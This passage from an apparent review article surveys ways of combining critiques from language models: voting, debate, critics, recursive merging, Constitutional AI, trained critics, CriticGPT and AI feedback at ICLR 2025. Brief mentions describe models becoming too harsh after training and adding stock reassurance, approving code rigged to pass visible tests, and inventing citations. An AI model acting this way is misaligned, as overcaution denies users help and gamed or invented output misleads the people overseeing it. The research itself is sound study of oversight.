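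This breaks the symmetry condition, because only the leader reads the others' responses, and only on questions where it is unsure. Yoa and colleagues also draw on a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote if at least one agent begins with a response that clearly fits the truth and some other conditions hold. This theorem is compatible with the martingale result, though it appears to contradict it, because the two assume different things about how agents read each other. In the martingale result, a good response is just another vote, while in Hu and colleagues' theorem it is evidence that can change how every agent interprets the question.

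On the 500 problems of MATH500, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 86.4% with a vote over seven answers, 74.8% with debate among three agents, and 87.2% with the selective method. The selective method solved four more problems than voting did. Its saving in computation is clearer, at about 1,100 tokens per problem compared with 5,200 for voting and 11,800 for debate. Running the selective method five times and voting on the results used about as many tokens as the seven-answer vote and scored 88.0%.

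Confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to which answers needed checking. The answers with the highest confidence were right 85.5% of the time, and those with the lowest confidence were right 50.9% of the time. A method that never rechecks high-confidence answers will therefore leave some errors uncorrected.

### When the majority shares a mistake

A majority vote among different models can score lower than the best of them, even though a panel should offer more chances to recover a right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but above the average model's score of about 0.75. Voting therefore helps a developer who doesn't know which model is best, but it can lose a strong model's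 advantage by giving weaker models the same weight.

When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them picked the same wrong option. Correlated errors limit the effective number of critiques, and they are especially damaging to a vote when they fall on the same option. If the wrong votes had been spread over three options, the right answer could often have won with fewer than half of the votes.

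At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the knowledge exists across the models but no unsupervised method can extract it. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues also tested only voting, so a critic that reads the models' reasons might recover some of the missed answers. But it would have to reject a wrong option that many models had chosen, possibly including the critic itself.

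### A critic that reads every candidate

*RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) tested such a critic on 350 pairs of answers from a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to say which of the two answers to a question was correct. In the full method, it first wrote ten separate verdicts with reasons. In a final call, it listed the strengths and weaknesses of all ten and gave a final verdict.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
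| Plain instruction, one verdict | 64.6% |
| Instruction to explain the topic to a beginner first, one verdict | 74.0% |
| The same instruction, with a self-critique in the same call | 70.4% |
| The same instruction, vote over ten verdicts | 77.7% |
| The same instruction, critic reads all ten verdicts | 78.6% |

The better instruction added 9.4 points, sampling and voting added 3.7, and replacing the vote with a critic added 0.9, or about three pairs. In a repeat on 100 pairs with three random seeds, the critic averaged 78.0% and the vote 77.4%, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

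Morandi also reports that the critic and the vote disagreed on 24 pairs, with the critic right on 18 and the vote on 6. That would be a net gain of 12 pairs, or 3.4 points, for the critic, which doesn't match the accuracy figures. The claim that the critic often picks a correct minority answer over the majority's is therefore doubtful.

The critic used only about 700 tokens of output, compared with 4,800 for the ten verdicts. Asking for a self-critique within a single call seems to have given worse results than leaving it out, although the two single-call tests also used different levels of randomness. When Morandi examined the remaining errors, he found that all ten verdicts had sometimes made the same mistake, such as approving code rigged to pass its visible tests. In those cases, reading the verdicts gave the critic no reason to suspect an error.

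### Merging several answers into a new one

Merging can use a good step from a solution that ends in the wrong answer, which a vote or a critic that picks a winner can't do. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a model writes N solutions to a problem, then reads a random group of K solutions and writes an improved one. It does this N times to produce a new set, and the process repeats. At the end, a program picks one solution at random, so the score does not depend on a final vote.

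With K = 1, the model repeatedly revises each solution separately, much as in Self-Refine. Venkatraman and colleagues found that even K = 2 was significantly better. With K = 2, the model can compare two solutions, and a disagreement between them shows where to look for an error, even though no call asks for a written critique.

On ARC-AGI-2, a test in which models have to infer the rule behind visual puzzles, the method raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%. It used 16 solutions, groups of four, and ten steps, or at least 160 calls per puzzle. It scored higher than Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost.

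This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that wrong drafts make later answers worse. But they also found that right drafts usually helped, and a group of four drafts is more likely than a single draft to include a right one. Keeping many more solutions than the model reads at once also preserves variety, so an early mistake doesn't immediately spread to all of them, though good steps also spread more slowly if the set is too large.

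Models can also be trained to merge better. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to combine its own solutions to mathematics problems by rewarding correct final answers. The trained model beat majority voting and the same model without this training by three to seven points on four competition tests. Venkatraman and colleagues found that training a model only to solve problems could make it worse at merging, and that adding examples with several candidate solutions corrected this.

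The advantage of merging over voting depends on the task. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), models that read the full reasoning in several answers outperformed voting on competition mathematics and a hard multiple-choice test. Voting was about as good on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect.

### Open-ended text

Two good summaries of the same article rarely match word for word, so a program can't take a vote by counting matching summaries. When Choi and colleagues tested debate on news summaries, they reported the best agent's score in each round instead of a vote. Word overlap with a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 27.6 for the best single agent, 26.9 after one round of debate and 28.3 after three. Debate made little difference by this measure, but word overlap is a poor guide to whether a summary is accurate.

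A model can instead choose among whole texts, as in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), where it picks the most coherent of its own answers. Coherence is a risky substitute for truth. In the Colombian law test, models whose free-text answers stuck more closely to the question tended to be less correct, with a rank correlation of −0.46. No model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for the correctness of its free-text answers, so these had far more room for improvement than the multiple-choice answers, but a simple vote could not be used to improve them.

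Voting on smaller units, such as individual edits, restores some of the benefit. Suppose a model writes five drafts about Marie Curie, and four date her chemistry prize to 1911 and one to 1921. A program that compares the drafts claim by claim would pick 1911, the correct year. It would have no good way to tell whether a claim that appears in only one draft is a valuable detail or an invention. A model that merges the drafts can keep such a claim, but it has to judge whether the claim is true.

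The martingale result carries over to such texts with an adjustment suggested by Choi and colleagues, which is to group responses by meaning instead of by exact answer. If a reviser weighs each objection only in proportion to how many critiques raise it, reading more critiques should not improve its expected judgment. It also has to weigh the reasons behind each objection, and the experiments with short answers suggest that models without special training often do this poorly.

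A new draft may not contain the errors in the original, as in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, while every critique of the original has to deal with them. This advantage of new drafts over extra critiques does not depend on counting votes.

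## Use in model training, human oversight and peer review

Most of the experiments so far scored revisions against known answers or a checklist. Developers who use critiques in practice usually have neither, so they judge the result by people's preferences, by a model that predicts those preferences, or by whether anyone acted on the critique. These measures are less exact than benchmark scores, but they cover things that benchmarks leave out, such as what a model learns from thousands of revisions and how people treat advice they are free to ignore.

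### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale use of self-generated critiques in training. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label which answers were harmful.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then gave the model a fixed instruction to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They gave it a second instruction to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the hacking. The model went through four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts. Each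 round used one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. Finally, the researchers trained a fresh model on the revisions from all four rounds.

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of repeated revision with preference models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The harmlessness score rose with each revision, while the helpfulness score fell. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and the benefit of later revisions was harder to see by reading them. Preference models are less reliable at high scores, so some of the later rise in the harmlessness score may not reflect a real improvement.

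All the critiques were about harm, so none of them covered which useful parts of an answer to keep. In the summary experiments, feedback on conciseness similarly made summaries less complete. In training, developers can compensate by adding other examples, as Bai and colleagues did by mixing in the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

Using more principles did not significantly change the harmlessness score, though it seemed to make the revisions more varied. Each critique still relied on a single principle, so this was not a test of pooling critiques.

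Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Critiques improved the harmlessness scores of small models, but large models scored almost as well without them. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. For large models, the instruction to remove harmful content probably accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers kept the critiques partly because critiques make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

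A second stage of training used reinforcement learning. A model chose the less harmful of two answers according to a principle, and those choices supplied the reward. In a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, averaging five chains of reasoning was slightly more accurate than using one. Drawing on all 16 principles also gave a more robust preference model than using the same principle throughout. Training on many judgments can dilute occasional mistakes, but it can also reinforce a consistent bias. A model trained for too long on these rewards became too harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

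### Training a critic on the revisions it causes

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained critics to write critiques that lead to better revisions. The critic wrote four critiques of each first answer, and the model that wrote the answer made five revisions from each critique. A larger model compared every revision with the first answer, giving 1 if it preferred the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it preferred the first answer. It made each comparison in both orders to cancel out any bias towards one position. A critique's utility is the average of its ten scores.

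The training aims to change the probability that the critic writes each critique according to the rule

new probability = old probability × exp(utility / 0.1) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(utility / 0.1) over the four critiques. Suppose their utilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The target makes the first critique 3.7 times as likely as before and the second only about a fifth as likely. Revisions based on the second critique beat the first answer more often than not, but the critic still learns to avoid it because a better critique was available.

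The results can also be used to compare self-generated critiques with a second pass without critique. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the revision to the first answer, counting each tie as half a win. In the last column, the critic is a copy of the answering model, and Yu and colleagues trained this copy with their method.

| Model | Second pass without critique | Critique by the same model | Critique by a trained copy |
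|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.7% | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.4% | 75.2% | 81.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.2% | 71.4% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.5% | 85.5% | – |

Ordinary self-critique helped the two weakest models but made little difference to the other three or made them slightly worse. Similarly, written critiques mattered less for large models in Constitutional AI. Training the critic raised the score by about 6 to 7 points in all three cases. The models are old, and a judge's preference is weaker evidence than a checked answer, but accuracy also rose. On school mathematics, average accuracy across the five answering models was 42.1% for first answers, 54.4% after a second pass without critique, 58.1% with critiques from the untrained Llama 3 8B, and 71.0% with critiques from its trained version.

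Yu and colleagues then reduced the number of critiques per answer to as few as two and the number of revisions per critique to as few as one. At the lowest setting, each answer needs four comparisons instead of 40. The preference scores, quality ratings and accuracy all fell slightly but consistently as they cut either number. With only one revision per critique, a single poor revision can make a good critique look useless, so the extra samples give the critic a more reliable signal. The results don't show that a reviser should read four critiques at once, because no revision used more than one.

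A simpler way to train a critic is to have a judge choose the better of two critiques without seeing any revisions. This worked less well. Critics trained this way wrote thorough critiques, but their suggestions were often vague. One such critic told the model to cite academic studies, and the model invented some.

A critique can also appeal to human graders without being useful. Graders compared the new critic's work with that of three others on 200 answers. They preferred its critiques by 8.5 to 50.5 percentage points, depending on the rival, and the resulting revisions by about 20 points against all three. Pairs of graders agreed on the better revision 74% to 80% of the time, but on the better critique only 59% to 63% of the time. A system that picks the most convincing of several critiques could therefore pick one that does little to improve the revision.

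### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Developers also train critics to judge which of two answers is better, then use the verdicts to train other models. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that rewarding only the verdict reinforces bad reasoning when it happens to lead to the right verdict, which can happen often because there are only two possible verdicts.

Their method trains a second model on a small set of human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of each pair should cover. It checks whether the critic's text covers each key point correctly (m points), omits it or covers it incompletely (u points), or gets it wrong (e points). The score is

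2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers six of ten key points and omits the other four scores 0.75. If it gets those four wrong instead, it scores 0.60, so a wrong statement lowers the score more than an omission. The critic receives this score only when its verdict is also right, so it gets no reward for a plausible critique that reaches the wrong conclusion.

Li and colleagues trained critics on 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of which came with human critiques. With both models they used, the critics improved on all seven tests of choosing the better answer, but the tests did not measure revisions. The formula counts only the listed key points, so an invented fault that contradicts none of them does not lower the score. If developers used the score to train critics for revision, they would need a separate penalty for such faults.

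### People who read model critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* describes an experiment in which people looked for faults in summaries. The model wrote eight critiques with different levels of randomness, and a program removed duplicates and put the critiques that the model rated most helpful first. People could click a button to adopt a critique and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

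With this help, people found about 50% more faults in about the same time. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help. Most of the additional faults were minor, though the number of serious ones also rose.

The help also led people to accept more bad critiques. On deliberately misleading summaries, valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the published proportions imply that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Saunders and colleagues compared eight critiques only with none, so the experiment doesn't show how much each additional critique contributed.

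*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked critiques of the altered programs. OpenAI used these rankings to reward the model during training. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred critiques by models to those by human contractors 63% of the time.

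The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include a given bug, but longer critiques also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. This is the p and q trade-off within a single critique. McAleese and colleagues controlled it with a search. The critic had to quote part of the program and comment on it, and it wrote four versions of this comment. The search kept the two versions that a reward model scored highest and extended each with another comment. After four rounds, it had 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

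reward score + length bonus × number of comments.

Raising the bonus makes the critique longer, so it catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones. Lowering the number of votes a point needs has a similar effect. Depending on the setting, critiques averaged two to five comments. The method builds most of its 28 candidates by extending earlier ones, so they aren't separate opinions.

Adding a person improved the trade-off between comprehensiveness and false claims. Contractors received the critic's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as the critic's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The critic alone did not achieve this combination at any length setting. People working alone made the fewest false claims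 but missed much more.

The contractors could also run the code and consult manuals, and they spent about 50 minutes per example when writing critiques. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from external feedback. A model that filters its own critiques without tools lacks these advantages.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Second reviewers who saw its critiques substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time, compared with 6% for those without critiques. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only examples in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and reading a critique could also persuade a reviewer to lower a rating wrongly.

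McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better checking produces a better model, because that would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting of the critic. They assume that catching more bugs will help, but note that a critic could introduce consistent biases. They also don't know which balance between missed and invented bugs would be best for training.

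### The ICLR 2025 trial

The largest practical test of merged feedback took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that commented on submitted peer reviews. It checked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the reviewed paper, and unprofessional remarks, but did not look for new faults in the paper.

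The system used five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two each wrote a list of comments separately, which was meant to make the feedback more varied. A third merged the lists, a fourth checked them for accuracy and clarity and removed trivial points, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

Four automated tests then checked that the feedback made constructive suggestions, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review, and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. None of these tests checked whether the feedback was true, which was left to the fourth copy of the model and the reviewer. The instructions also allowed the system to say that a paper already answered a question only if it was certain and could quote the passage, so it made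 few such comments.

Before the review period, the organisers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would be eligible for feedback. The system selected 22,467 reviews and sent feedback on 18,946 of them. It sent none on the rest because it judged 2,692 good enough already and its feedback on the other 829 failed the tests. Reviewers who received feedback got three or four comments on average and could ignore them all.

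Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The groups are not perfectly matched, because the first figure excludes reviews that the system considered good enough. But even if none of the selected reviewers without feedback had made a change, the update rate among all selected reviews would be 22.4%. Being selected for feedback lengthened a review by 14 words on average. Authors' replies to these reviews were 6% longer, and the reviewers' responses to the authors were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate did not change significantly.

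The evidence that reviews became better is weaker. Two AI researchers compared old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from those by reviewers who had used more than 60% of the feedback they received. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar's summary for the conference, gives the 89% without this condition, which makes it sound like the effect on all reviews, even though most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing.

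A model estimated that reviewers used 12,222 of the 69,836 comments, or about 18%. Those who updated their reviews used around two thirds of their comments, and they used a larger share when they received fewer comments. This fits the decision to remove trivial points, but the number of comments was not randomly assigned. A review with many problems may attract more comments and take more work to repair. The trial did not compare feedback based on two lists with feedback based on one, so it can't show whether the second list made the feedback more useful.

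Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had taken part. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their judgment of the paper. People can therefore reject good advice because they think it oversteps, and a low rate of use doesn't show that most of the comments were bad.

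### Feedback sent to authors

An even larger experiment sent AI feedback directly to authors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,020 papers posted online in early 2024. For about half of the papers, the researchers received an email with a link to feedback that combined a review of the paper, alternative titles and a grammar check.

Over the next month, this produced about one extra revision for every 200 papers (0.005 per paper). Few authors revised their papers in any given month, so this was a 12.55% increase. The effect was clearest among authors earlier in their careers and those outside English-speaking countries, who may have less access to other feedback.

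The main result measures the number of revisions, not their quality. The control group received no email, so the email might have worked partly by reminding authors of their paper. Wang and colleagues argue against this because the revised papers seemed to contain more substantive changes, but that analysis was exploratory. Their estimate includes authors who never opened the feedback, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

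The difference from ICLR is partly in effort and timing. At ICLR, reviewers received a few comments about an hour after writing a short text, while these authors received feedback on a whole paper one to five months after posting it. In 2026, ICML, another machine-learning conference, offered authors feedback before they submitted their papers, when they still had a reason to revise. Its system gave separate feedback on each section of a paper, with a summary at the start.

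### When the reviser can ignore bad advice

In the p and q model, the union rule is much less harmful when the reviser rejects most false points, but reading more critiques still requires better judgment. In the original example, one critique does more good than harm if the person reading it is more than 1.7 times as likely to act on a true point as on a false one. With five critiques, that ratio must exceed 3.4. Even someone who acts on 70% of true points and 10% of false ones would gain almost nothing from the four extra critiques. Their score would rise from +1.3 to +1.4, and they would have about 17 different points to read instead of 6.

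Ignoring points at random makes the gain or loss from a revision smaller but can't turn a loss into a gain. The 18% rate of use at ICLR therefore isn't evidence that reviewers filtered out bad advice, since nobody checked how many of the unused comments were valid. CriticGPT provides better evidence of selective judgment, because contractors removed false claims without making the critiques noticeably less comprehensive.
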